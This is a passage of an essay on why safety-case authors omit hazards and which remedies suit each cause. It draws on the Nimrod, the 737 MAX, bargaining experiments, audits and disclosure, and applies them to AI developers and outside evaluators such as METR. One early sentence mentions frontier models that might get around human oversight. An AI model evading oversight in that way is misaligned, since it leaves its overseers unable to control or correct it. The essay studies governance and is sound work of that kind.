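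METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much an outside reviewer can depend on the developer. Some of METR's conclusions rested on assurances from OpenAI that it couldn't check, including assurances about how the company had trained the model. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

Such a condition doesn't show that anyone removed a criticism, but readers can't tell whether anyone did, and METR helped them by disclosing the condition. METR has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it differs from the auditors in Gujarat whom the plants hired and paid. It still needs the companies' cooperation to see their models before release, and a company that disliked one report could be less helpful the next time.

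Governments have begun to regulate what developers publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses severe risks under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight, to some models it uses internally.

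The Californian law, passed in 2025, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. B would therefore have reason to worry, while A and C could plead good faith if their mistakes were reasonable. The law also requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire any.

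### Should developers argue for safety or report the risk?

Haddon-Cave concluded that the ministry should keep safety cases but call them "Risk Cases", to make clear that they are about managing risk and don't assume safety. He endorsed the York engineers' advice that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" and say where more work is needed. He also wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write the documents, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft.

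His advice to write safety cases in-house is hard to apply to AI. For the Nimrod, it meant taking the work away from the company that had sold and modified the aircraft. An AI developer that writes its own safety case already does the work in-house, but it also sells the system.

Some AI researchers would go further and give up safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, believes that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people worse at working out what is true. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. In a 2025 post, he predicted that AI companies probably wouldn't manage to make high-assurance safety cases if powerful AI arrives soon.

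If Greenblatt is right about that, requiring a safety case could encourage dishonesty. Suppose a rule allows a company to release a model only if the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 1,000, but its staff put the chance at one in 100. If the company is determined to release the model anyway because its competitors won't wait, it has a strong incentive to find an argument for the lower figure, and its staff may come to believe that argument. If it only had to report its best estimate, it could write "one in 100", and everyone else would at least know how large the company thought the risk was.

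Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases as practised in AI. Engineers who follow the established method are supposed to gather evidence about risk throughout a system's life, so they should already be doing what he wants. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have borrowed the method's name without much of its substance, so the record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust the AI version.

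This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case worked in one of those other industries. They had access to the method, the notation and experienced safety engineers, yet still produced what Haddon-Cave called a culture of "paper safety". Anyone who defends safety cases as they ought to be has to explain why AI companies, which face greater commercial pressure, would do better.

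Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal that reviewers should read a "risk case" alongside each safety case. They point out that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that the proposal would fail. A ministry can reject an idea for reasons that have little to do with whether it works, and a second document arguing against release would be close to SCSC's "unsafe case".

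The strongest argument for keeping safety cases comes from H73, the fire hazard on the Nimrod. BAE's reports listed it as open, as a neutral risk report would have done, but nobody acted on it. A list of open hazards doesn't commit its author to anything, so it is much harder to attack than a safety case claiming that every identified hazard has been dealt with, which a single open hazard would refute.

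That only helps if someone compares the claim with the list. In the speech, Haddon-Cave recommended Kelly's warning about diagrams that state "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a separate hazard log, where the truth is more complicated. An AI company's equivalent would be a confident summary above hundreds of pages of test results.

A developer could publish its best estimate of the risk, including everything that counts against the model, and a separate argument for releasing the model despite that risk. An outside reviewer could then accept the estimate and still reject the argument. In the example, the staff could report a risk of one in 100 without having to pretend it was one in 1,000, but the company would have to defend imposing that risk on everyone else.

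## Why each explanation calls for a different remedy

An AI developer that had to publish its best estimate of the risk would have to mention every danger its staff knew about, but it would still omit any that nobody had looked for. Most remedies for one-sided safety cases have a similar gap, because they address only one of the reasons a hazard gets left out.

A better search method would lengthen author A's list from six hazards to ten, but B's would stay at six because B knew about the other four and hid them. A duty to disclose known hazards would bring B's list to ten, provided B obeys, but leave A's at six. The reviewer will accept a total risk of up to eight of these hazards, so under the wrong remedy the reviewer would see only six and approve an unsafe system.

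### Starting from the hazards

Remedies for bias change either the question the author has to answer or the way the author searches. Leveson wants to change the question, so that certifying a system consists of "attempting to show that it is unsafe". Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts with an accident the engineers want to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause it. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, give it at all, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

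In Kelly's industrial press example, the accident is that the press closes on somebody's hand. The command to close is dangerous whenever a hand is in the way, so the engineers have to find out how the controller would detect one. A command to open is useless if it arrives after the press has passed the point of no return. Both problems can arise when every part works, so a search for failed components could miss them.

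This should help author A, who now has to ask the same questions about every command, including those in parts of the system that have never caused problems. It won't help if A forgets a command or answers carelessly. The best practical evidence is still the missile defence assessment, although the analysts' independence may explain part of its success.

### Putting doubts on the record

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a method that keeps the claim of safety but demands more of the evidence. The two computer scientists want authors to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. They recommend thinking in terms of a measure from the philosophy of science:

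weight = (P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c))

Here P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Strong evidence has a weight near 1, useless evidence has zero weight, and counter-evidence has negative weight. In most cases they would accept rough judgements such as "low" or "high" instead of numbers.

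The measure would have helped the engineer who ran all 20 tests in familiar operating conditions when the system could be dangerous only in unfamiliar ones. The system was certain to pass those tests whether or not it was dangerous, so their weight is (1 − 1) / (1 + 1) = 0. If the engineer had run ten tests in familiar conditions and ten in unfamiliar ones, a dangerous system would have passed them all less than 2% of the time, and 20 passes would have a weight of about 0.97. The engineer can do this calculation before running any tests, but must first suspect that the system might behave differently in unfamiliar conditions.

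Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to search for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, and to record what became of each. The author may show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or consciously accept it as a remaining risk. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) adds that the record lets later reviewers find their doubts already answered.

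A different team might also write a "countercase", a full argument that the top-level claim is false. A countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed, and a separate team may raise objections unrelated to the original argument. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby said that the usefulness of countercases had yet to be evaluated. Their *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) cites one small but realistic example of the whole method, with others in development. An example can show that engineers can use the method, but finding out whether it uncovers more hazards would require comparing it with ordinary practice.

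In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Richard Hawkins of the University of York has safety case authors challenge their own arguments. They write one level of the argument, list the significant challenges to it and deal with each before starting the next level. Independent reviewers come in later. Hawkins thinks authors will consider only the positive side if they leave all the challenging to reviewers.

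Hawkins demonstrates the method on an insulin pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The challenges include a doubt about whether the log is complete and a report that earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions. The author adds allergic reactions to the log and to the argument. The example illustrates the method well, but Hawkins supplied both the missing hazard and the person who noticed it. He leaves for future work trials on more complex systems and trials by engineers who didn't devise the method.

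If Mercier and Sperber are right that people go easy on their own arguments, the author isn't the ideal challenger. But an author who finds a problem halfway through the design can still address it with reasonable effort. A project could combine the two methods by having the author challenge every level and another team attempt a countercase at one or two major milestones.

SCSC's guidance is less elaborate. SCSC would redefine a safety case as one that describes the "safe" and "unsafe" characteristics of a system, and would count a case as successful even if it showed that the system wasn't yet safe. It advises engineers to ask colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?", and to have people play devil's advocate in meetings. It also hopes that authors who learn about cognitive biases will guard against them. SCSC reports no trial of any of this and admits that the literature it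 cites doesn't typically offer reliable solutions.

### Litigants who listed their weaknesses

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a bargaining experiment which suggests that some of this advice is better than the rest. The experiment used the same motorcycle accident case as the 1995 bargaining study, this time with 98 MBA students in 49 pairs. Every five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in pretend legal fees, and the students' results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class.

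All the students learned their roles and read the file. Students in 23 pairs then received a short note saying that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are unpleasantly surprised by the judge. The note included instructions to think carefully about those weaknesses and write them down. The other 26 pairs went straight to their predictions and the bargaining.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
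|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

These are large effects for a few minutes' work, though the percentages represent only nine pairs and one pair. The $4,676 is also a rough estimate, with a standard error of more than $6,000, so a fair amount of bias may have remained. The note told plaintiffs that they tend to expect too much, so some may have lowered their predictions only because they could tell what the researchers wanted. But the students also settled sooner, with their grades at stake.

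In earlier work, the same researchers had only told people about the bias. This changed neither the size of the bias nor the number of settlements. Those who were told expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Spamann's reminder to law students to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect either. Giving safety case authors a blank page headed "weaknesses of this argument" might therefore help more than a lecture on confirmation bias, which probably won't do much.

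Babcock and colleagues cite several experiments in which similar exercises reduced other biases. People became less overconfident when they listed reasons why they might be wrong, and instructions to "consider the opposite" eliminated bias in how people took in evidence and tested hypotheses. A limited search found no direct replication of the exercise with the litigants. The effect was much smaller when Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the 1995 study, so there may be less bias to remove by listing weaknesses than the 1997 figures suggest.

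The exercise seems best suited to author C, who found all ten hazards but dismissed four. C has the odd sensor reading on file and would have to list it as a weakness, so the reviewer could judge it even if C still thought it meant nothing. The exercise would help A less, because A hasn't seen the evidence for the other four hazards, whereas the litigants had the whole file and only needed to weigh it differently. A might still write "we tested only in familiar conditions", which would be valuable if somebody then ran the missing tests.

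### Appointments, audits and penalties

Remedies for advocacy try to make candour in the author's interest. A regulator can change who appoints and pays the author or reviewer, check the work against an independent search, or give authors more to lose from concealment. Gujarat's pollution audit reforms combined the first two.

Safety regimes already use parts of this. Britain's nuclear and offshore regulators charge companies for the time spent assessing their safety cases. The companies can't choose a more lenient assessor or withhold the fee after an unwelcome answer, which protects the reviewer's independence but doesn't change the author's incentives. In Australia, according to official guidance quoted by SCSC, the offshore regulator can require the operator of a proposed installation to provide a validation of it, and they agree on the scope before the operator submits the safety case.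 The operator still has to arrange the validation, as the plants in Gujarat arranged their audits before the reforms.

After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which gave the FAA the power to approve the company employees who check designs on its behalf. The act also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, with civil penalties for knowingly failing to do so.

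Another model is the set of accounting rules, mentioned by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*, that separated auditing from consulting so that a firm risked less consulting work by objecting to a client's accounts. A similar rule for safety would stop a consultancy from assessing one of a company's systems while hoping to write the safety case for the next.

Checks and penalties can partly replace each other. Suppose hiding the four hazards would save B's company £1 million in redesign. A second team searches 20% of systems from scratch and finds hidden hazards 80% of the time, so the company gets caught 16% of the time and keeps the £1 million the other 84%. To make concealment unprofitable on average, the penalty must be more than £0.84 million / 0.16 = £5.25 million. If the second team searches 40% of systems, a penalty of just over £2.1 million is enough.

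A company close to bankruptcy may not care about either penalty. The calculation also works only if the regulator can prove concealment when it finds a missing hazard. If it can't, it must either leave B unpunished or punish A as well.

### Telling the reviewer about the conflict

The easiest remedy is to require authors to disclose who is paying them and what they stand to gain. Loewenstein and colleagues observe that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes some form of this disclosure. Disclosure seems harmless, since a reviewer who knows about the conflict can be more sceptical.

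*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can do harm. In the experiment, people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins they had seen only briefly, with advice from someone who could examine it closely. The guessers earned more for an accurate guess. Some advisers did too, but others earned more if the guess was high, and only some of the guessers knew this.

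People generally didn't discount biased advice enough, even when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice worse, because advisers who expected some scepticism had a reason to exaggerate further and felt morally entitled to do so after giving fair warning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jar holds £16. An adviser with a hidden interest says £20, and the guesser believes it. When the adviser has to disclose the interest, he says £25 instead. The guesser subtracts £3 for bias and guesses £22. The extra suspicion was justified, but the guess is now £6 too high instead of £4.

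Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) ran further studies of both the strategic exaggeration and the feeling of moral licence in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, but gave the advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

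Other experiments have had results more favourable to disclosure. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews research, some of which suggests that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can prevent the harm. Cain and Banker are sceptical, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. If they are right, disclosure is better suited to B than to C. A reviewer who learns that C's employer needs approval may well doubt C's honesty, find that C is honest, and become less cautious.

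A statement of interest probably makes little difference in a safety case, because every reviewer knows that an oil company wants to open its platform. It would be more informative to disclose that a supposedly independent assessor's next contract depends on the developer. The reviewer would not learn what the four missing hazards are from either disclosure. A duty to disclose counter-evidence is therefore a very different remedy from a duty to disclose a conflict of interest, even though people call both "transparency".

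### The wrong remedy for the author

Suppose a regulator assumes that bias is the problem and sends B on a training course. B learns about the 2-4-6 experiment, passes the test and submits the same six hazards. The course may even make things worse, because B can now cite it to reassure the reviewer, and can blame unconscious bias if the other four hazards are ever discovered.

Requiring a list of defeaters has a similar weakness with B, who can fill the list with doubts that are easy to answer. Bloomfield and Rushby accept something close to this point in a footnote about the 737 MAX, where they say that Boeing wasn't following established safety requirements and that their own methods "cannot operate effectively outside a genuine safety culture". This is a considerable limitation, since a regulator mostly needs protection from companies that lack such a culture.

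Now suppose the regulator suspects advocacy and gives A a fixed salary from a central fund. A still has instructions to show that the system is safe, so A looks in the same places and finds the same six hazards. The salary should help C, but perhaps less than hoped, because in experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, agents on a flat fee still leaned towards the client they were advising. The regulator may also have to change whom C reports to and works beside.

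A duty to report all known hazards doesn't help with A either, and it can give a company a reason to become more like A on purpose. Imagine a study with a 20% chance of revealing a hazard that would cost £10 million to fix. Without the duty, the company could do the study and keep the result quiet, but with it, the study carries an expected £2 million in repairs on top of its price. A company that worries more about the repairs than about an accident may decide not to do the study.

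To prevent this, the duty has to cover the search as well as its results. The author could register each test before running it, as drug companies must do publicly for many clinical trials, and list the parts of the system that nobody examined. The reviewer would then know that the author had run ten tests and reported five, which is what Milgrom's sceptical customer needs to know. For A, the list would show where to look next.

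Reversing the claim creates the opposite danger of excessive caution, which Bloomfield and Rushby warn can lead to the rejection of good systems. Suppose a system has only six real hazards, and the reviewer ought to accept it. Engineers whose task is to show that it's unsafe report all six, plus three that don't exist. The total comes to nine in a million, and the reviewer rejects a safe system. If somebody checks the list and removes one false hazard, the system passes. A reversed claim therefore needs a second stage in which engineers try to eliminate the doubts they have raised.

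The next table shows how many of the ten hazards each of the four authors would report under various remedies, if every remedy worked perfectly and everyone followed the rules.

| Remedy | A (poor search) | B (deliberate omission) | C (motivated reasoning) | D (argues the side assigned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better method of searching | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reversed claim | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Pay and prospects that don't depend on approval | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
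| Duty to report hazards the author believes in | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Duty to report every hazard considered, even if dismissed | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows differ because of a small change in wording. C doesn't believe in four of the hazards, so C can honestly leave them out of a list of known hazards, but not out of a list of hazards C considered.

### Choosing without a diagnosis

A regulator usually can't tell which kind of author it is dealing with. If it could adopt only one remedy from the table, the choice would depend mostly on how many authors are like A. Better searching completes the list only for authors like A, while the broader duty to report completes it for all the others. If everyone obeys the duty, it is the better choice unless more than half of all authors are like A.

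Some authors who resemble B will disobey the duty. Suppose 40% of authors resemble A, 30% resemble B, and the rest resemble C or D. The duty then produces a complete list in 60% of cases if every B obeys, and in 45% if half of them lie. Better searching produces a complete list in 40% of cases. Together, the remedies produce a complete list in 85% of cases even if half of the Bs lie, so there is a good argument for adopting both unless one of them is very expensive.

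There is some reason to think that somebody often knows about the missing hazards. MIT Energy Initiative notes that in a surprisingly large number of accidents, people had detected the unsafe conditions beforehand. But investigators look hard for ignored warnings after an accident, and the person who noticed the problem may never have met whoever wrote the safety case. A duty to report would work better if it made the writer ask operators and maintenance crews what worried them.

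The broader duty should add little work for the author, because a well-run project already keeps a log of its hazards and tests. The author mainly has to attach the log and explain any differences from the safety case. The reviewer will need more time, because B can hide the important hazards in a long list of dismissed ones. Authors could reduce this problem by ranking the hazards by how much each would add to the total risk if it were real.

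Changing the instructions is cheaper still. A customer can ask the author to "find out whether the system is acceptably safe and report what counts against it", and the only added cost is the search itself. This should help D and might help A. SCSC cautions that an organisation could need significant resources to revisit all its existing safety cases, but it could wait until each one is due for revision.

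An independent second search can help with all four authors because it doesn't rely on the original author's skill or honesty, but it is expensive. If a search costs £200,000 and a regulator receives 100 safety cases a year, repeating every search would cost £20 million a year. Repeating 20 chosen at random would cost £4 million and still give every author some reason to expect a check.

Random searches would also help the regulator tell bias from advocacy. When the second team finds a missing hazard, the regulator can look for it in the author's own records. An author who never recorded the hazard needs a better search, while one who recorded it but left it out needs a stronger reason to report it, or perhaps just clearer instructions. After a year or two, the regulator would have a rough idea of which remedy deserved more money.

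A stricter remedy is also more likely to reject safe systems. Suppose 90 of the 100 systems are safe, and the reviewer currently approves all of those and five of the ten unsafe ones. With a reversed claim, the reviewer catches four of those five but also rejects nine safe systems. If approving a safe system does one unit of good and approving an unsafe one does nine units of harm, the change prevents 36 units of harm and gives up nine units of good. If approving an unsafe system does only two units of harm, the change prevents eight units and still gives up nine. So reversed claims make most sense where an accident would be catastrophic, as in a reactor or an airliner.

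Rejection and delay can be dangerous too. If a new insulin pump would prevent one death a month compared with the old one, six extra months of review would result in six more deaths, so the review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than six. Nobody seems to have made the measurements needed to compare remedies this way.

Heavy penalties are the hardest remedy to justify before anyone knows the cause. If most authors leave out hazards because of cognitive bias, a penalty for every missing hazard would mainly punish honest mistakes. A regulator could avoid most of this by punishing authors only when they leave out something that appears in their own records, and by punishing them more heavily for destroying or falsifying those records.
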